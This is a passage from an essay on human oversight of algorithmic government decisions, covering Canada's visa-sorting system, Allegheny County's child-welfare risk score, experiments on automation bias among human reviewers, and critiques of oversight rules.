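In *Luk v. Canada* (2024), the Federal Court held that using algorithms or AI to process applications is not in itself unfair, though an applicant can still argue that the decision in her own case was unreasonable. *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, a 2026 news report from New Canadian Media, found no independent review of whether the newer sorting system produces uneven results. This gap is serious because a parliamentary committee had already concluded in 2022 that racial bias contributed to low study permit approval rates for French-speaking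 Africans.

### Departments score themselves

The department that wants to use a system answers the questions about it, and a lower score means fewer duties. If the department does not know an answer, the official instructions are to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never studied how its system affects disabled applicants could therefore score lower than one that has studied this and found a problem. Treating unknown answers as high-risk would give departments a reason to investigate.

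The visa assessment shows how much room there is for judgment in rating a system's impact. IRCC rated the system's impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that it only sorts files and approves eligibility. Das and colleagues compared this rating with Reddit posts in which applicants described delays that disrupted weddings, job offers and help from parents during a pregnancy. People who post about their visas are not a representative sample, and officers rather than the system may have caused many of the problems. Still, a delay can do lasting harm even if the visa is eventually approved, and IRCC gave little sign of having considered such harm.

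Peer review should provide an outside check, but the department chooses its own reviewers. For the visa system, IRCC published a 2018 review by the National Research Council, completed the year before the directive began. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that this review does not cover everything in the directive. The reviewers concentrated on the model. They praised the decision tree for its transparency and suggested trying more complex methods. IRCC declined because those methods would be harder to explain.

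It can also be unclear who is responsible for the answers. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers work permits, lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC". The current questionnaire asks for the name of the responsible assistant deputy minister, which is closer to Finland's practice of naming an official.

The government does have some checks in place. Departments must complete the assessment twice, at the design stage and before launch, and produce evidence on request. The Treasury Board's secretariat oversees compliance, and the 2025 changes added more detailed questions. Publication has also had some effect, since researchers could find the weak points in the visa assessment only because IRCC had to release it. It would be better if someone outside the department checked the answers that determine whether a system is rated Level II or Level III,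 because a human must make the decision from Level III up.

### What the officer's signature adds

Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argues that once software marks a file as high-risk, officers tend to look for reasons to refuse it. If the two-minute figure is an average, some files may get much more time than others. If half took 30 seconds because software had already approved eligibility, the other half could get up to three and a half minutes each, which is still very little time to weigh someone's finances, family ties and reasons for travelling.

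IRCC's best answer is that officers cannot simply defer to the system's analysis because they do not see it. Ziaie Moayyed herself has seen risk labels in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. But hiding the analysis also prevents officers from checking it. When software approves someone's eligibility, the officer who signs the visa may never have considered eligibility, and has no explanation to examine if something seems wrong. A later section covers experiments on human reviewers, which give a better idea of how much such checks can catch.

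The department also told New Canadian Media that its tools do not make or alter decisions. That is hard to reconcile with its own website, which describes tools "making some decisions" on routine cases. A more accurate claim would be that an officer takes responsibility for every visitor visa and that only an officer can refuse one.

When an officer refuses an application, the quality of the officer's work matters more than the signature. CILA (2025), an association of immigration lawyers, has asked IRCC to train officers to engage better with applicants' evidence. Other lawyers complain of standard phrases that could apply to almost anyone. The Toronto Star reported that IRCC refused one applicant for permanent residence after a review assisted by generative AI invented details of her job. IRCC says officers may not use generative AI to decide applications. If the report is right, the reasons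 for refusal included a machine's mistake even though an officer made the decision.

A refused applicant can ask IRCC to reconsider or go to the Federal Court, which is expensive. She cannot formally challenge the way software sorted her file, and the lawyer Yameena Ansari says the records available to applicants contain no simple note of whether software sorted it. IRCC could add this note after the officer has decided, so that it would not influence the decision. The department could also send a random sample of files to officers without using the usual tiers, then compare the results to find out whether sorting affects refusals.

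## Child protection in Allegheny County: a machine scores, a person decides

Deciding whether a child is safe at home takes judgment, so Finnish law would leave the decision to an official. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, also leaves it to officials but gives them a machine's estimate of the risk. Since August 2016, staff who receive a report of possible neglect have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score the family from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to send an investigator. Unlike Canadian visa officers, Allegheny's staff see the software's result, but they get no explanation of it.

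### From a phone call to a score

In July 2021 researchers watched a caseworker handle a report about a single mother (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). A friend had alleged that she was using drugs and neglecting her four children, aged five to seventeen. Some of the children had serious dental problems, and someone had reported the family a month earlier because one child was missing school.

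Pennsylvania's staff first sort each report by type. The county must investigate any report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. Most other reports allege neglect, and the county may investigate or dismiss them. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the county investigated 44% of neglect reports between 2010 and 2019. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped design the tool.

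A caseworker writes up the report, looks up the family's records, recommends what to do and then runs the tool. The tool uses birth records, earlier reports to the agency, and records from the courts, the jail and other county services. It does not use race. For each child, it predicts the chance that a court will order the child removed from home within two years if the county investigates. The caseworker sees only the highest score among the children.

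The mother's family scored 11, which the caseworker thought was low. The caseworker still recommended an investigation because of the combination of drugs, young children, truancy and bad teeth, and would have dismissed the report if it had contained only one or two of these. A supervisor makes the final decision.

Very high and very low scores come with a default. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves a dismissal. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, a low-risk notice recommends dismissal, but staff can investigate without special approval. This makes it harder to dismiss a high-scoring case than to investigate a low-scoring one. The county has changed these cut-offs over time. The investigators who visit families do not see the score.

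In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use and mentioned no replacement. The county has updated the model several times since 2018, but much of the research covers the first version, which also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal by a court is related to harm, but it is also a decision by officials and judges.

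### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault fed some wrong figures into the model, often zeros where a family had a record. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. It used 27,575 records from January 2015 to December 2017, one for each child in each report, and left out cases in which staff had no choice.

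Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its launch, but among cases whose correct score called for the high-risk default, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also discounted many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. Among the cases investigated, the agency provided services in more than half of those with scores that were too low and in 15% of the others, so staff were not just investigating more families to be safe.

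Staff were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen marked for the high-risk default, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Many of the wrongly marked families would probably have scored fairly high even without the error, so some of these investigations may have been justified. Below the highest band, staff showed little sign of noticing inflated scores.

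The caseworkers may have avoided the errors without recognising which scores were wrong. They made their recommendations before running the tool, so they could have just given the score little weight. If so, the study supports asking staff to form their own view first, but leaves open whether people can recognise a bad score. The laboratory experiments in the next section test that more directly.

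The recalculated scores may also make the staff's decisions look slightly better than they were. Some differed from the originals because the agency had updated its records as a case developed, for example by naming a different adult as the suspect. If investigations produced some of those updates, the original scores of investigated cases could look too low in hindsight. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these updates changed the scores less than the fault did.

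### What the model did not know

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff coped because they had other sources of information. They knew what the caller had said, could still see the correct records in the county database, and had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool did not display the figures behind a score. If it had, staff might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the figures and stopped opening the original records.

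Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors to find out what else they knew. One family scored 20, the maximum, after a judge asked the agency to look into the family. The caseworker wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody and investigating the home would have been no use. In another case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool gave a low-risk notice, but the caseworker planned to investigate because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before. Staff also complained that a family could score high when an anonymous caller repeated an allegation that the agency had just investigated and found baseless.

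In these cases, staff had information that the model lacked or could not interpret, most importantly the allegation itself. Having such information is a much better reason to override a score than trusting one's own predictions. A caseworker who has only the model's records, and limited time to read them, will probably not improve on its prediction.

Caseworkers seem to pay attention to very high or low scores and disregard middling ones. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports this pattern, based on word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions about a tool of this kind. When the caseworkers disagreed with a score, they blamed its emphasis on the past and its lack of context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. Their explanation is plausible, but an official can nearly always name some context that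 a model lacks, so giving this reason doesn't show that the override was right.

The figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues imply that Allegheny's staff depart from the high-risk default 34% of the time. Cheng and colleagues, using corrected scores and a longer period, report 21%. On either estimate, staff used their power to override far more often than the Dutch grant officers did.

### Racial disparities with and without staff

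Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened between 2016 and 2018 if the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else. Under this rule, the county would have investigated 71% of reported Black children and 51% of reported white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 61.8% of the Black children and 52.8% of the white children, a gap of 9 points.

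The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated the analysis and found gaps between Black and white children's investigation rates of 17.9 percentage points under the rule and 7.1 under staff. These gaps are harder to compare than those in the first study, because the rule would have investigated about 59% of the children and staff investigated only 47%. But the disparity was also smaller under staff when measured as a ratio. Black children were 16% more likely than white children to be investigated under staff, and would have been 36% more likely under the rule.

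The county never planned to let the tool decide alone. An agency considering such a tool would want to know how staff who use it compare with staff who don't. In the corrected data, the gap hardly changed, from 7.8 points before the launch to 7.1 afterwards. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger effect over a longer period. Among 79,725 neglect reports, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the launch, from 10.9 points before it. The gap later widened again, except among reports with the highest scores, where the high-risk default usually applies.

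The two findings are compatible. Staff decisions were less racially uneven than decisions based on the score alone would have been, and the high-risk default probably made the staff's own decisions more even. But a comparison of the years before and after the tool's launch cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the county, and designers of the tool wrote the more favourable study.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

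*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that deals with that problem. It took place in a large Colorado county, using a similar tool from the same group of designers. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to have their scores either available to staff or hidden. Teams of about five people discussed each report until they agreed. Unlike in Allegheny, no score triggered a default.

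Children in the group with scores available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This evidence is suggestive, since a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them.

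The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more high-scoring families. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often when they had the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. If so, the tool passes Simon's test for a new component, because it turns hundreds of records into one number.

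Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions, using assumptions that favoured it. Teams with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for giving staff a score than for the claim that staff improve on the algorithm. It provides little evidence about race, since only 170 of the children were Black.

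A newer trial gave different results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. There was no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Reports may have fallen partly because more of these children no longer lived at home.

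Foster placements can be a misleading measure of a model's success. If the people who decide on removals see a score that predicts them, the score can influence their decisions and help make the prediction come true. Allegheny reduces this risk by not showing the score to its investigators.

### Families with long files

The main criticism of the tool is that it relies on records that cover some families more fully than others. A parent's use of public mental health services appears in the county's data, but visits to a private therapist do not. Each report to the agency also adds to the records used for later scores. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research arguing that heavy surveillance of some families becomes built into tools like Allegheny's. Nine of the 13 staff in the study by Cheng and colleagues said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact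 with public services and too low if they had little.

According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, a 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents.

The county replies that the tool supports professional judgment and does not replace it. It commissioned an outside evaluation and an ethical review, which approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than the earlier approach. The county also says that, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without benefits. It stopped using benefits data in the model in November 2018.

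These replies meet only part of the objection. The 45% figure means that benefits did not lower the score for more than half of families. One supervisor pointed out to Cheng and colleagues that other records, such as those on mental health or crime, may be more common among people who receive benefits. Removing one kind of data may therefore not remove the pattern. Ignoring a family's history entirely would also be risky, because earlier reports can be a real warning. The county could at least publish how much a long file raises the score when none of the earlier investigations found anything wrong.

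Critics also worry that a score can influence how staff see a case before anyone has properly considered the allegation. The county's procedure protects caseworkers from this influence, because they make a recommendation before running the tool, but it does less to protect supervisors, who make the final decision after reading a report with the score attached. Supervisors could record a provisional decision before they see the score, which would also show how often the score changes their minds.

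### Harm that nobody sees

If the county dismisses a report, it may never find out what happened to the child, so researchers have to measure harm indirectly. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the county's outside evaluation, judged dismissals partly by whether anyone reported the child again within two months. By this measure, a dismissal would count as accurate if the child was harmed at home and nobody noticed. Removals from the home are also a poor measure of harm, because the decision to investigate affects whether a removal happens.

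Results based on such measures can change when the data are corrected. Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for staff using it. With the corrected data, the tool scored 48.4% and staff 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also pointed out that staff weigh immediate danger as well as the outcomes the model predicts, so the comparison covers only part of their job.

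Hospital records, which the Colorado trial used, are better evidence because the child protection agency does not produce them. But many mistreated children never go to hospital, and the records do not capture the distress that an unnecessary investigation causes a family. So for most individual overrides, we cannot tell whether the official was right. The studies can show that staff used relevant information, and the Colorado trial suggests that children did better on average when teams had the score and were free to disagree with it. Assessors in Australia's aged care system have since lost that freedom, as a later section explains.

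### Staff who remember working without the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who joined after the launch would handle wrong scores as well as those who had learned the job without scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior staff who had done the job before the tool arrived. New staff may be right to rely on a useful score while they learn, but they would also be more vulnerable to a fault like the one in the tool's first version.

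The tool is ten years old, and child welfare agencies tend to have high staff turnover, so Allegheny probably has few screeners left who have worked without it. The county could have new staff assess some reports without the score, then discuss with an experienced colleague how their assessments differed from it. It could also tell them how their cases turned out. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool, screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had sent for investigation or dismissed, which gave them little chance to improve.

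## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

In Allegheny County, researchers usually couldn't tell whether an official who overrode a score was right. In an experiment, researchers can choose the cases, control the quality of the machine's advice and compare people who see it with people who don't. The results matter for European law because the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, relies partly on human reviewers to limit harm from automated systems.

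### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for assessing benefit, asylum or visa claims, as well as tools for hiring and lending. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Reviewers are also expected to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for policing, migration and border control.

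The duties for benefit and asylum tools were due to start in August 2026. An EU amendment that year, published on EUR-Lex, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes their design.

The AI Act's requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias is weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on the companies that provide systems while neglecting design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A developer might satisfy the requirement with a paragraph in the manual. Article 14 does not specify what share of a system's errors reviewers must catch, or require anyone to measure it.

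### When review adds errors

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors, but they also spoil a share *w* of its right answers by replacing them with wrong ones. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

If a machine makes 10,000 benefit decisions and gets 5% wrong, it makes 500 errors. Reviewers who correct 40% of those errors fix 200 and leave 300. If they also wrongly change 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 285 errors. The total is then 585, so review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%, even though the reviewers are more than 13 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one.

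Review reduces errors only if *c* divided by *w* is greater than (1 − *e*) divided by *e*. This gets harder as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after the same review | How much likelier reviewers must be to change a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 4 times |
| 5% | 5.85% | 19 times |
| 1% | 3.57% | 99 times |

These reviewers correct more errors than they introduce only when the machine is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. Below that rate, review may still be worthwhile if some errors are worse than others. For example, an agency might reasonably accept 285 overpayments to prevent 200 wrongful refusals.

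Review can also limit the harm when a machine fails. If a faulty software update suddenly raised the machine's error rate to 30%, the same reviewers would bring the rate down to about 20%. The Allegheny tool had a fault of this kind, and staff overrode many of the scores that were too low. An agency could find such a fault more cheaply by checking a random sample of cases, but that would not protect the people whose cases were left out of the sample.

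Automation bias lowers *c*. In a summary of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice, for example by refusing a claim because the system recommended it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. People can also trust a machine too little, often after false alarms, which tends to raise *w*.

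### People follow advice that suits them

Public administration researchers have looked for a second bias, *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice that fits a stereotype or existing belief and discount advice that doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both biases in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2022. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

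In the first experiment, 605 citizens were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 citizens, also varied the teachers' ethnic background and found the same result. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

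The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a risk model that took nationality into account. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but if they are right, civil servants may become less alert as they forget the scandal.

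In these experiments, people did not defer to an algorithm more than to an expert. The results are sometimes cited as evidence that officials don't defer to machines, but participants could have trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much. An agency deciding whether to install a system also needs to know how its staff would decide without any advice.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where or how to police. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. Officers like these would probably reject a bad recommendation that seemed odd to them, but accept one that repeated their own mistake.

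### Professionals who knew the system was biased

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a much larger test, recruiting 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the test.

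The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received money and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models ignored both.

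Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. The researchers told everyone who received advice what kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

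Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic, discriminatory model as the fair one. Without advice, they had slightly favoured women. The fair model's advice removed this preference, while the generic model's advice turned it into a preference for men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

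Yet these professionals often didn't follow the model. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the reviewers showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The reviewers ignored a lot of profitable advice, but their choices still reflected some of the discrimination, so a high override rate is poor evidence that oversight works.

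The payments may explain part of this, because participants earned nothing for being fair, but real employees also have targets. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines.

People seem easier to influence when they have little other information. In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with four of the five equally qualified. The researchers simulated the AI's advice so they could set its bias, which they based on their earlier study of real systems. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice, but with biased advice they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of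 the time. Because the qualified candidates were equally good, participants had no obvious reason to disagree with any single recommendation, and might have noticed the bias only by looking at several together.

Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious preferences. Making people aware of bias may therefore help a little.

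### What 106 experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures them in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

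People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The comparison with people alone is the relevant one when the law requires a person to decide, as it does for the safety of a child. An agency that could lawfully let software decide, as Finnish Customs does, should compare human review with the software alone.

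The average includes both gains and losses. Combining people and AI gave better results than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One group of experiments in the analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI that was 73% accurate on each task. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people with the AI were 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and people with the AI were 90% accurate, which was better than either alone.

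The error formula implies that participants judging the hotel reviews changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, even if they corrected none of its errors, but that those classifying the birds corrected at least 63% of its errors, even if they changed none of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which would explain the pattern.

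They also found losses on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and a small gain on tasks that involve creating things such as text or images (*g* = 0.19), though chance could explain the gain. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. An agency might therefore get more from an official and an AI writing a letter together than from an official approving the AI's refusal. But a letter that gives reasons for a decision involves both kinds of work, and few of the experiments involved writing.

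The results varied greatly between experiments, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined explained only some of the variation, so −0.23 is not a reliable forecast for a particular benefits office.

### Stronger models

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared before agencies had access to today's language models. The scores therefore describe older systems, but the pattern behind them is probably more durable. As models improve, they will outperform officials on more tasks, and human review tended to make the AI's results worse on such tasks. Better models also make fewer errors for reviewers to correct, which raises the standard reviewers must meet under the formula.

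*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged a language model's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right. No review method had an overall advantage, but showing people arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. In the second study, participants could research the question online, and they became more confident in the model's answer even when it was incorrect. So giving an official time and a search engine does not guarantee an independent check, because she may look mainly for evidence that the machine's draft is right.

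The paper also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging research and found that people had probably done well partly because they had information the models lacked. This advantage shrinks as models get more information. An official may keep an advantage where the missing information is local and recent, such as what a claimant said on the phone that morning, unless the agency gives it to the model too.

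Fluent text poses a particular problem for reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling that they understood a subject well when they had learned very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It gives no reason to think that better models fix the problem. Giving the review to a machine doesn't necessarily avoid it either, because language models can also over-rely on other tools, a risk relevant to a later section on AI auditors.

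We still lack good measurements of how many errors trained caseworkers catch in a current model's drafts, and how many correct drafts they spoil. The older studies suggest what could go wrong, but an agency can't take its values of *c* and *w* from them.

### How far a survey resembles an office

The Joint Research Centre's participants had experience of hiring or lending, but their task was to predict how well strangers would add up numbers or how much money they would return. Those interviewed thought the task was relevant to their work, but objected to the characteristics they had to use and to how the AI presented its recommendations. A real recruiter can call a referee or ask a colleague, and may have to work with the person she hires.

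These differences could lead experiments to understate how well human review works. Gaudeul and colleagues limited their models to the information that participants would also see. This made the comparison fair, but it removed the main advantage of Allegheny's caseworkers, who knew what the caller had alleged. Officials also know that a court or a supervisor may examine their decision, whereas a survey participant risks losing a few euros at most.

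Experiments can also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Participants make a dozen decisions, while an official may review files all day for years. The AI in the bird and hotel experiments was wrong more than a quarter of the time, so attentive participants would soon have seen an error. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a problem also found in airport baggage screening. An official who has seen 200 correct drafts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

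The experiments probably overestimate how well reviewers catch machine errors in simple cases, where everything relevant is on the screen, but may underestimate it in cases that depend on a conversation or a home visit. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Police officers and civil servants make better participants than members of the public, but a survey still doesn't reproduce their normal working conditions.

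### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan drew on the older evidence and examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies can make matters worse by legitimising bad systems. An agency that wants to use an unreliable or unfair tool can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who may have had no realistic chance of catching the error. The public gets a false sense of security, and nobody has to ask whether the agency should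 use the tool at all. Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, made a similar complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green proposes instead that an agency justify using any algorithm for a given kind of decision before it adopts one. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people could provide that oversight. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

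Agencies can run limited trials to study how people use a system before fully adopting it, even though such evidence is hard to get in advance. The county in Colorado randomly hid a risk score from staff in some cases, and learned more in 16 months than most agencies learn in years of full operation. A trial could also start with old cases whose correct outcome is known, so that mistakes harm no citizens.

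The objection that Green asks more of new systems than of existing offices is harder to answer. Unaided officials make mistakes too, and in the 106 experiments people generally did better with AI than without it. If approval took years, an agency might keep a worse process just because it was already in place. The evidence should therefore show how the new arrangement compares with the current one, rather than with an ideal reviewer who catches everything.

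Human review has purposes other than accuracy. A claimant may want to explain herself to someone who can change the outcome, even if software would have reached the right answer more often. Green's criticism applies to agencies that present review as protection against errors without testing whether it works. An agency that offers review mainly as a hearing should say so and find another way to control errors.

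### Making review better

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. Allegheny's caseworkers already work this way. But the official then has to do the whole case herself, which would remove most of the benefit of automation for millions of routine files. The method could also increase *w*, not just *c*, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against a machine that is right, particularly if, like the Dutch police officers, she trusts advice that confirms what she already thinks. An agency should therefore test whether final decisions improve, not only whether staff disagree with the machine more often.

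The meta-analysis found no significant effect from giving people explanations or confidence levels. In some studies, explanations increased over-reliance on the AI, but they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, if a system links to a claimant's payslip and highlights the relevant figure, an official can see in seconds whether the system read it correctly. She has little to check if she is told only that the claimant's income is too high.

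More time per case should help in principle, but none of the experiments above tested it, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not analyse it as a factor. How an agency distributes the time may matter as much as the total. Reviewing 10,000 files for five minutes each takes about 833 hours. If the agency could identify 1,000 files that contained half of the machine's 500 errors, it could spend the same hours on those files alone, at 50 minutes each. Even if reviewers performed no better than before, correcting 40% of errors and wrongly changing 3% of correct answers, the overall error rate would fall from 5% to about 4.2%. If the extra time helped them correct 70% of the errors in those files, it would fall to about 3.5%.

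This depends on knowing where errors are likely. The other 9,000 people would get no review unless they asked for it, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of their files. Vaccaro and colleagues also favour dividing the work in advance, with the AI handling only the parts it does better. Only three of their 106 experiments had tried this, and the average gain could have been due to chance.

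An agency could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. A benefits office could mix a few deliberately wrong drafts in with the real ones and withdraw them before any letter went out. If reviewers caught about 40% of the planted errors, about 90 of them would be enough to estimate the true rate to within 10 percentage points. Planting errors would also give staff a reason to stay alert.

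Measuring the damage that reviewers do takes far more cases. To estimate a *w* of 3% to within one percentage point, the office would need about 1,100 drafts that it knew to be right. An agency that tested only for missed errors could easily conclude that strict reviewers were helping when they were making its decisions worse.

Feedback should help reviewers learn when to trust the system. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for it, and for clearer guidance on when to override, but the researchers did not test whether either would have improved participants' choices. In most offices, feedback arrives late or never. Appeals provide some, but mainly about wrongful refusals. An official who hears only about her wrongful refusals might start to approve too many claims without getting better at telling good claims from bad ones.

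An office that plants errors can tell the reviewer the right answer the same day. But it can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and it needs to know the right answer. If the rule behind the decisions is unlawful and everyone in the office believes it is sound, nobody will think to plant that mistake or know the right answer.

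## Robodebt: an Australian debt system that stopped checking its own facts

From 2015 to 2019, under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits through a service called Centrelink, used averaged tax data to claim back money that many people did not owe. The rule behind these decisions was unlawful. Officials had legal advice against it before the scheme began, but the government still applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces the Commission's overview, which describes how officials checked debts before the scheme and what changed.

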